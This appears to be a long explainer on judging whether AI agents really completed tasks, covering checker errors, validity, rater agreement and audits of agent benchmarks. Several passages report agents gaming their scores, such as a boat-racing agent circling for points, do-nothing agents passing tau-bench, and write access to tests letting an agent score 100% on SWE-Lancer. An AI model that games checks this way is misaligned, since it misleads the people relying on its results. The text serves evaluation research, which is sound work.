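# How to judge whether an agent did the task when the headline metric cannot tell

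## How an agent's score is produced and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, observing its surroundings, acting, and observing the result before acting again. Researchers and developers mostly report an agent's performance as one number, the headline metric. This is usually the points collected in a game, or the percentage of tasks passed in tests of agents that write software or operate a computer. Either number can be high when the agent did not do what people wanted, and low when it did.

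The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The agent's reward was the game's score, which awarded points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect that progress when it added CoastRunners to an internal benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong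 way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

The game counted the points correctly and the agent was good at getting them, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that scoring points meant racing. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) retells the story and concludes that a reward function is possibly flawed evidence of what the designer wants, and that trouble starts when people treat it as the definition. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have seen that it wasn't racing, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

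### From an instruction to a percentage

Unlike CoastRunners, which awards points throughout the race, tests of computer-using agents often give a reward only at the end. *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains 154 such tasks, set inside a real copy of Microsoft Windows. One task is "Make the line spacing of first two paragraphs into double line spacing". Each task has a configuration file containing the instruction, the steps for setting up the machine (such as downloading and opening a document), anything the evaluation needs afterwards (such as a correct copy of the document) and the method of comparison.

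Then the agent starts work. At each step it receives the instruction, the titles of the open windows, the clipboard contents and some representation of the screen, such as a screenshot. It responds with an action, which may be a click, some typing or a few lines of Python code, and the machine carries it out. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Researchers call the record of everything the agent observed and did a rollout or trajectory.

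A program called the checker then decides whether the rollout counts as a success. For the line-spacing task, it can compare the agent's document with the correct copy. Most checkers of this kind return 1 or 0. Some return a fraction, for example when the script measures how closely an image the agent produced resembles a reference. If the task is infeasible, the agent gets the reward for recognising that.

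The return is the total reward over one rollout, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the number of steps. In Windows AgentArena every term except the last is zero, so the return is the checker's verdict; in CoastRunners it is the final game score. The headline metric is the average return over all the tasks. For the best version of Navi, the agent that Bonatti and colleagues built, it was 19.5%, against 74.5% for people working unassisted. This percentage does not show whether the agent set the spacing on its first click or wrecked the page and then repaired it.

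An agent's score can depend on which part of the rollout the checker reads. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A checker that queries the database doesn't rely on the agent's claim, though it will still miss a second, unwanted reservation unless its author included a test for one.

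Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and must also choose how to combine the results. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). As Anthropic points out, the choice of headline figure depends on whether a user needs one good answer or needs the agent to work every time.

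### False passes and false fails

A flaw in either the task or the checker can make a verdict misrepresent what an agent can do. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask for "task validity", which means an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability under test, and "outcome validity", which means the checker reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. A task with a shortcut lacks task validity, so the verdict may be right about the rollout and still mislead about the agent. When outcome validity fails, the verdict on the rollout is itself wrong.

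A false pass is a rollout that the checker scores as a success although the agent did not do the task. For example, a software agent may submit a fix that passes every test but leaves the bug in a case that no test covers. In a false fail, the agent did the task but the checker scored a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated airline booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. Some scoring methods produce false fails by design. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes offline tests, which compare an agent's actions with one recorded demonstration and reject every other route to the goal. One agent's score rose from 12% to 36% when its developers ran it on live websites instead. Such errors are not rare in checkers that people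 rely on. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of audited fails across five benchmarks were wrong verdicts, including those caused by broken tasks.

How much damage this does to the headline metric is a matter of arithmetic. Let s be the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the checker fails, and f the share of real failures that it passes. The observed pass rate o is then

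o = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

The first term counts the successes that the checker passes, and the second adds the failures that it passes by mistake. Statisticians have used this relation for decades to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

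Suppose an agent really succeeds on 40% of its rollouts (s = 0.40), and the checker fails 15% of the successes (m = 0.15) and passes 10% of the failures (f = 0.10). Out of 100 rollouts:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Task not done | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The observed rate is 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40, which equals the true rate because the six false passes offset the six false fails. But 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. A developer who reads the 40 passes to learn what the agent does well will be studying six failures among them, and anyone who trains a new agent on those passes will be training it on the same six failures.

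The cancellation is also a coincidence. Lee and colleagues show that the bias vanishes only when the true success rate s equals f/(f + m), which here is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. The measured score is too high below that rate and too low above it. With the same m and f, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 17.5%, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 70%, so a real gap of 70 points shrinks to 52.5. An agent that never succeeds would still score 10%, and one that always succeeds would score only 85%.

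All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, and there is no reason they should be. An agent that has learned a checker's weak spots, as the boat did with the lagoon, raises its own f, the share of its failures that the checker passes. If such an agent truly succeeds 34% of the time and has an f of 20%, with m unchanged, its observed rate is about 42%, which ranks it above the better agent at 40%.

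The pass rate alone cannot determine the true success rate and the checker's two error rates, because it gives one equation for three unknowns. An observed pass rate of 0.40 could come from a true rate of 0.40 and a perfect checker, or from a true rate of 0.25 and a checker that passes every success and one in five failures. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at rollouts and establish what happened. The formula can then be used to calculate s from o.

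Precision and recall are standard measures of a checker's errors. Precision is the share of the rollouts it passes that are real successes, here 34 of 40, or 0.85. Recall is the share of real successes that it passes, which is 1 − m and here also 0.85. Both depend on what the checker is meant to find, which here is successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) instead measures recall for defects. It reports that an automated judge of agents in commercial use had a recall of roughly 0.2, so the judge finding no defects was very weak evidence that there were none.

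### Validity and reliability

A measurement is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, and reliable if repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. These terms come largely from psychology, where testers needed a way to justify measures of things nobody can check directly, such as personality (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025), systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, reduces validity, while random error reduces reliability.

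A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still be worthless. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a checker that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The checker always passes the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Running it again won't reveal the error, and there is no second rater whose disagreement could.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 software repairs and compared how often they submitted a repair with how often the repair passed the project's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a repair on 100% of runs, but only 44% of runs passed. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted all five times and failed all five times, often with much the same wrong repair. A company that tracked only submissions would have seen a perfect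 record and chosen GPT-5 over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which submitted on only 70% of runs but passed on 50%. The project's tests also produce some false passes and false fails, but these errors would have to be enormous to close the 56-point gap between GPT-5's submission and pass rates.

The opposite case is a measurement that is right on average but varies from run to run. Suppose an evaluator draws one task at random from a well-made collection, runs the agent once and checks the result carefully. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time may pass on one draw and fail on the next, so a single result is a poor guide to its success rate. But the procedure isn't biased in either direction, so the average over many draws settles near 60%.

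A measure can be reliable without being valid at all, as the Paris checker shows. But low reliability limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate, because noise weakens every correlation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states that the correlation between a measure and an outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. At a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling is about 0.63, however good the idea behind the test. Repeating the test reduces noise but doesn't correct a checker that is wrong in the same way each time.

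### When two raters agree

When people or models judge rollouts, we assess their reliability by whether they agree. The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of rollouts on which two raters give the same verdict. It greatly overstates their reliability when they give most rollouts the same verdict.

Say two raters each pass 90 of 100 rollouts, and they agree on 86. That sounds good. But raters who handed out passes at those rates without looking would both pass a rollout with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got. With A for the observed agreement and E for the expected agreement,

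κ = (A − E) / (1 − E) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Both raters passed 83 rollouts, both failed 3, and they split on the other 14. Kappa is only 0.22 because each rater passed 90 rollouts, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. Had each passed 50 and again agreed on 86, kappa would have been 0.72. The second rater failed only three of the ten rollouts that the first failed, so if the purpose was to find failures, the two barely agree on what a failure is.

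Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows for data in which nearly every item falls into one category. It also applies only when the same two raters judge every item. For larger or changing panels, Caban recommends two related coefficients, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also use 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The safest practice is to publish the raw counts alongside the coefficient. Many papers neither report a coefficient nor explain why they left it out. In a survey of 55 hand-picked works on evaluating agents, Caban found 26 with no chance-corrected figure.

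Raters can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong, since two people can misread an instruction in the same way. To test for this, evaluators usually mix in anchor cases, which are items whose correct verdict is already known. Similarly, Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, a known working answer that should pass the checker. If it fails, the task or its checker is faulty.

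When neither the return nor a checker shows whether the agent did the task, evaluators can use other methods. They can ask people to watch recorded rollouts and mark each one a success or a failure, or to compare two rollouts side by side and say which did better, as Shah and colleagues did with agents in Minecraft. For professional work, they can ask an expert whether the finished product is acceptable. They can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task, and have graders mark each criterion separately and then combine the marks into a score. They can give the rollout to a model judge, a language or vision-language model that reads it and gives a verdict. Or they can check the run logs against a behavioural checklist, a set of yes/no questions about how the agent acted that stays the same across tasks.

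## Automatic scores that pass failed work and reject good work

Most benchmarks grade agents with a program, which can process thousands of rollouts at little cost. The program may compare the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, compare its answer with a stored one, inspect the files or database records it leaves behind, or run tests on the code it wrote. All four methods produce false passes and false fails, for different reasons.

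### Matching actions to a demonstration

Action matching tests an agent without a working phone or computer. Evaluators record a person doing a task, show the agent the recording up to some point and ask for the next action. The score is the share of predictions that match what the person did. Developers of phone agents reported this score on Android in the Wild, a 2023 collection of 715,142 human demonstrations.

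Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested whether the action-matching score predicts success. They sampled 120 of the tasks, ran three agents on them in an Android emulator and had people judge whether each rollout succeeded. Auto-UI-large beat its smaller version, Auto-UI-base, on action matching but completed almost none of the tasks, while Auto-UI-base did clearly better. Kendall's rank correlation between action matching and human judgement, which is 100% for identical rankings, was 66.7%. If the human demonstrators are ranked alongside the three agents, there are six pairs, and reversing one of them gives exactly this value, (5 − 1)/6.

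Action matching is misleading because the evaluator returns the agent to the demonstrator's path after each prediction, so mistakes don't affect later steps. A wrong tap loses one point, but in real use it may open the wrong app and ruin every later step. An agent that picks the right action 90% of the time and cannot recover from an error will finish a ten-step task only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

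The demonstrations were also a poor standard. About 36% of those Pan and colleagues examined had failed, because the person stopped early, did a different task or got a detail wrong. An agent that copied one of these would get full marks despite failing the task. The sample is small and the agents are long out of date, but newer agents don't remove the flaw because it is in the scoring method.

### Matching an answer

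Some tasks ask for information, such as the cost of the last order a customer cancelled. The strictest checker accepts only an answer identical to the stored one, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A looser checker searches the reply for the stored answer. This allows extra words, but it also passes a reply that includes the right answer among wrong ones, or one that denies the right answer, as in the Paris example.

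Zhu and colleagues found that a few tasks in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, would pass a reply containing the entire database. They also examined WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and estimated that its scores overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Part of the overestimate came from a language model that graded some of the answers and accepted an empty reply where the stored answer was "N/A".

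### Comparing the final state

A state checker compares the document, settings or database after the run with what the task should have produced. It doesn't have to interpret the agent's words, but whoever writes it has to foresee every acceptable result and choose which other parts of the machine to examine. A correct result that wasn't foreseen produces a false fail, and damage outside the examined parts produces a false pass.

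State checkers also go out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on desktop software, includes tasks on live websites, and its checkers locate parts of a page by names in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered the best open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

A different flaw in tau-bench lets an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing. Agents there serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o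 passed 35%.

To catch faults like this before release, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of errors. Its core is the two conditions described earlier, task validity and outcome validity. The impossible tau-bench tasks violate task validity because an agent can leave the database in the correct final state without knowing anything about airline tickets.

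For task validity, developers following the checklist should clear out data left over from earlier tasks, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and use an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. They should also investigate odd results, such as an agent that passes only the hard tasks. For outcome validity, the advice depends on the kind of checker. A state checker should cover what ought to stay the same as well as what ought to change.

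Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark where an agent could score 100% without solving anything because it had write access to the tests.

### Re-reading 150 failed rollouts

The 15.3% error rate reported in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* comes from an audit of 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The rollouts came from public collections that include the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two models that can read images, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately classified each rollout as a genuine failure, a success that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. They also recorded the cause of each genuine failure.

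Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the rollouts without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These included all 74 rollouts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. The groups' shared label was final, and a majority vote settled the cases where they differed. For the other 46 rollouts, the auditors kept the label both models had given.

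| Benchmark | Failures read | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (business forms and orders) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
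| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In a WebArena task about the top ten posts in a books forum, the agent correctly listed the five that recommended a single book, but the checker failed it. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another.

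The overall rate of wrong verdicts, 15.3%, is a rough figure because the auditors' own labels disagree. On the 104 rollouts that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa between a human group and a model was only 0.19 to 0.32. These rollouts are harder than average because they include every case that had divided the models. Even so, the share of wrong verdicts on them ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who labelled them. The published 95% interval for the overall rate, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts only for sampling error, not for this disagreement.

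The labels also depended on what the raters could see. When the auditors removed the screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Anyone who audits from text logs alone will probably miss many of a checker's mistakes.

The rates in the table are shares of recorded failures, whereas m in the earlier formula is a share of real successes. The audit's overall share of false fails, leaving out broken tasks, is 10.7%. If a checker passes 40 of 100 rollouts and 10.7% of the 60 fails are really successes, that adds about 6 successes, so the true rate is about 46% if there are no false passes. False fails of this kind matter most for agents with low scores. For an agent that passes only 10 of 100, the same share adds nearly 10 successes and almost doubles its score.

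There may well be false passes too, but the auditors read only failures, so they could not have found any. Finding no false fails in 24 rollouts also doesn't prove much about WorkArena. If one in ten of its fails were wrong, a sample of 24 would still include no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

### Unit tests and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The usual checker for software agents is a set of unit tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, takes its tasks from problems that developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent's code must pass two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and passing it again shows that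 the agent has not broken anything those tests cover.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix. An agent that solves the problem another way may fail because a test expects a particular function name or error message. An agent can also pass despite mishandling a case the developers didn't test.

In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that passed the screening. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that another audit a year later found 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Zhu and colleagues report that such errors put 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard in the wrong order.

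In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI abandoned that benchmark, largely because models had seen its tasks in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks also come from the history of real projects. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the benchmark.

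In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They had to form a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

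OpenAI sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that works.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that the agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

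Low-coverage tests produce false passes, and the other defects mostly produce false fails. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers labeled 9.4% of the benchmark as having low-coverage tests, and the cheaper AI-assisted review labeled 4.1%, so it found fewer than half as many of the defects that inflate scores.

Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since a task with low-coverage tests is broken but still solvable.

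A model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), even though nearly a third of the tasks are broken. By the AI-assisted count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the project's own solution from its training data. Because a model can pass a broken task from memory, removing the broken tasks may change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

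OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It traced many of the defects to the use of problem reports and tests from open-source projects, which were part of long conversations between people and rarely form a complete specification. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for evaluation.

### Submitting wrong work on purpose

Evaluators can look for false passes by giving a checker work they know is wrong. Software engineers have long tested their tests this way through mutation testing, in which they plant a fault in a program and see whether any test fails.

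Zhang and colleagues did this while building Veritas, a system in which an AI agent writes checkers for tasks that have none. They wanted to compare its checkers with official ones, so they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. They took 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and submitted four kinds of work: the reference solution, an empty run, near-misses that omitted one step or got one detail wrong, and harmless variations such as an extra look-up.

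The checker judged everything correctly on 89 of the tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but passed at least one near-miss, catching only 53% of the near-misses on average. On the last 24, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, and the empty run got full marks on 23 of them. So the flaw that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 was still there. The checker never rejected a harmless variation, so all the errors found were in the agents' favour.

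Other official checkers had similar gaps. DeepSWE is a programming benchmark with handwritten checks meant to accept any working implementation. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from its reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still got full marks. In Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, they confirmed that 27 of 82 checkers either accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. One checker for a data-processing task compared totals but did not check whether individual records were correct. The problem was smaller on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, where checkers for 6 of the 33 tasks they could test accepted a damaged output that violated the instructions.

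These are counts of tasks with at least one known gap. They don't give the share of agents' recorded passes that are false, because Zhang and colleagues built most of the wrong submissions themselves. Real agents' mistakes may be easier or harder for the checkers to catch.

WorkArena's checker gave no wrong verdicts on the 24 failures audited, but it did much worse when *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested for false passes. Abrich started from each benchmark's own correct solution and made one change to it. Some of the modified solutions left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, while others did all the requested work but also altered something the agent hadn't been asked to touch. After each run, Abrich inspected the saved data separately rather than rely on the checker under test.

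The two benchmarks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already held the right value by default. However, WorkArena's checker, called once after the agent submitted a form, passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in an extra field. The checker includes a script to detect unrequested changes, but the script's record usually disappears before the checker reads it. When Abrich ran the checker after every step instead, it caught the extra change in 16 of 24 runs.

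The two WorkArena results are consistent. The checker tests the requested fields strictly and accurately, so a rollout it fails usually has something wrong with it. It checks the rest of the record much less thoroughly, so a pass shows that the agent made the requested change, but not that it left everything else alone. Abrich planned 84 of these comparisons, but technical problems left 48 unresolved, so the finding covers 12 fields in two kinds of form.

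The checker for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, had a narrower gap in that it could miss repeated actions. Abrich repeated the agent's last change to the stored data in 48 tasks, and the checker passed 39 of the runs. The repetition had no measurable effect in 33 of these, but it did in the other six. In one, a colleague was sent two payment requests for the same dinner. Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and include the dinner task, so they would reward the duplicate request as highly as the correct run.

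Abrich, whose company makes tools that check the effects of automated actions, chose the changes after reading the checkers' code and doesn't claim that they are typical. Agents do make this mistake: among 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call. But all 29 had already failed, and none of the 89 passing runs repeated it. Abrich also cites two attempts to re-score published AppWorld successes. Gao and Zhou found the evidence consistent with success in all 220 runs they examined, while a second group, which graded the runs more often, overturned 17 of 142. Estimates of the share of false passes on this benchmark therefore range from zero to about 12%.

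### Whether better checkers would be enough

It is reasonable to treat these as ordinary programming errors that developers should fix. For each of the two affected AppWorld task types, Abrich added one line to the tests that required the right number of new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed.

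Developers can also find faults before release. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, reports testing its checkers on work that the task authors had already decided should pass or fail. After repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 alternative solutions, and rejected empty deliveries and reports that gave results without the files to support them. This is much more testing than most benchmarks do, but empty deliveries and unsupported reports are easy to reject. The 33 leaky tau2-bench checkers also reject an empty run, and their faults were found only by testing them on work that was almost correct.

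People tend to notice false fails sooner than false passes, probably because a rejected solution prompts someone to investigate, while nobody has reason to complain about an undeserved pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite in which coding agents rebuild defunct software, and lists 28 defects that the suite's developers found in their own checkers. In all but one of these cases, the developers first blamed the model rather than the checker. Of the 28 defects, 24 were false fails and only 2 were false passes, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who looked for both, found mostly false passes.

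That suite's developers did find useful warning signs. If several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is more likely to be wrong than they are. If the prescribed method cannot reach the required accuracy, no agent that follows the instructions can pass.

Language models can do part of this checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, checker and computer set-up and asks it to find contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, whose tasks had been through several rounds of human review, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the checker looked for drug names. Experts had also re-reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks from another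 benchmark and corrected 24 problems in 17 of them. Five models together found 20 of the 24, and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

That is practical for any benchmark, but someone still has to sort the real defects from the false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues used a model to audit Agents' Last Exam, it reported 723 suspected defects, and only 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. They could test 70 of these, and the tests confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on their machines.

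Letting models write the checkers is less promising so far. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, had each model write checkers, and tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden submissions. Its main score adds the percentage of valid work accepted to the percentage of invalid work rejected and subtracts 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. When all the models used the same agent software, the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1. Its checkers rejected 94.6% of the invalid work but accepted only 67.4% of the valid work.

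All 19 models tended to reject correct work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, checked a credit card application against a list of permitted operations it had written. The list left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so all nine correct solutions were rejected. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VerifierBench, found the same tendency in Veritas, whose checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Using generated checkers instead of official ones would therefore replace many false passes with false fails.

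Many false rejections are avoidable. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of them came from checkers that rejected every submission for their task. Running one known correct solution would have exposed all of these checkers, but the models had none to run. A person who writes a reference solution for each task could catch most of the worst checkers, but not those that accept the reference and reject every other valid approach.

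Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and dropped 45 because the official checkers had defects. They dropped all 37 of their Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because a program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

Better checkers are worth having because they can remove most of the errors described here when a task has a definite result. But somebody first has to discover each error by reading rollouts or planting faults, and a repair covers only what its author thought of. One of the 13 earlier runs that passed Abrich's improved tests had started playing music that nobody had asked for, and neither the old nor the new tests detected it. A checker that examines only results also can't detect whether the agent broke rules along the way, or whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes every test.

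Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks. The audits need to cover passes as well as failures, because an audit of failures alone can only raise scores. An audit of failures alone would have found no errors in WorkArena's scoring.

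## People marking recorded rollouts as success or failure

When nobody can write a reliable checker for a task, a person can watch a recording of the agent and decide whether it succeeded. In absolute rating, the rater gives each rollout one verdict without comparing it to another. The headline metric is then the share of rollouts that raters passed.

DeepMind developed a version of this method for agents in a simulated 3D home full of furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, makes up an instruction or a question, and another, the solver, has to carry it out or answer it. DeepMind recorded a very large number of these games between people and trained agents to play the solver, mostly by imitation. Setters can ask for almost anything in their own words, so no program can check the results in general.

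*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes an early form of the procedure. Raters could skip backwards and forwards through a recording. They marked it as successful or unsuccessful, and for successful recordings they also marked the moment the solver first succeeded. Skipping made this much faster than playing alongside the agent, and DeepMind collected about 10,000 rated recordings for each agent.

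### The Standardised Test Suite

Two years later, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, turned this into a fixed test called the Standardised Test Suite. The agents were small by today's standards and the team did not release its environment, data or rating tools, so the suite is now of interest mainly as a design. It works as follows:

1. The team searches a month of recorded games between people, none of them used in training, and picks ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions. Every category includes easy and hard scenarios, so that the test can separate weak agents as well as strong ones.
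2. The simulator replays the start of the original game. The agent observes, but its avatar repeats the human solver's actions.
3. At a chosen point, often just after the instruction, the agent takes control and acts alone for a fixed time.
4. The team records ten of these continuations for each scenario, which makes 1,600 recordings per agent.
5. An annotator watches each recording and places one marker, at the first success or the first failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the annotator marks a failure.
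6. The team ranks agents by the share of recordings marked as successes.

In one scenario the instruction is "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion. The second agent moved skilfully and clearly understood part of the instruction, but the people marking the recordings gave it a failure, the same mark as an agent that stood still.

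The categories help interpret the overall percentage. An agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, many of which have only a few possible answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. The raters were right to mark lucky guesses as correct, but the questions lacked task validity because an agent could pass them by guessing.

### How well the suite predicts live results

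The team's standard for comparison was live interaction, in which a person plays the setter with the agent and judges the results. Each session lasts five minutes and contains 3.5 instructions on average. About 2,200 sessions are run per agent, which takes roughly 180 hours. The scores also vary from person to person, and people tend to give easier instructions to weaker agents, which makes those agents look better than they are.

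The suite gives every agent the same instructions and needs less than a sixth of the human hours. After adopting it, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

The team used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the suite and two automatic measures ranked agents in the same order as live interaction did. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.81 for the suite, 0.64 for scripted probe tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities.

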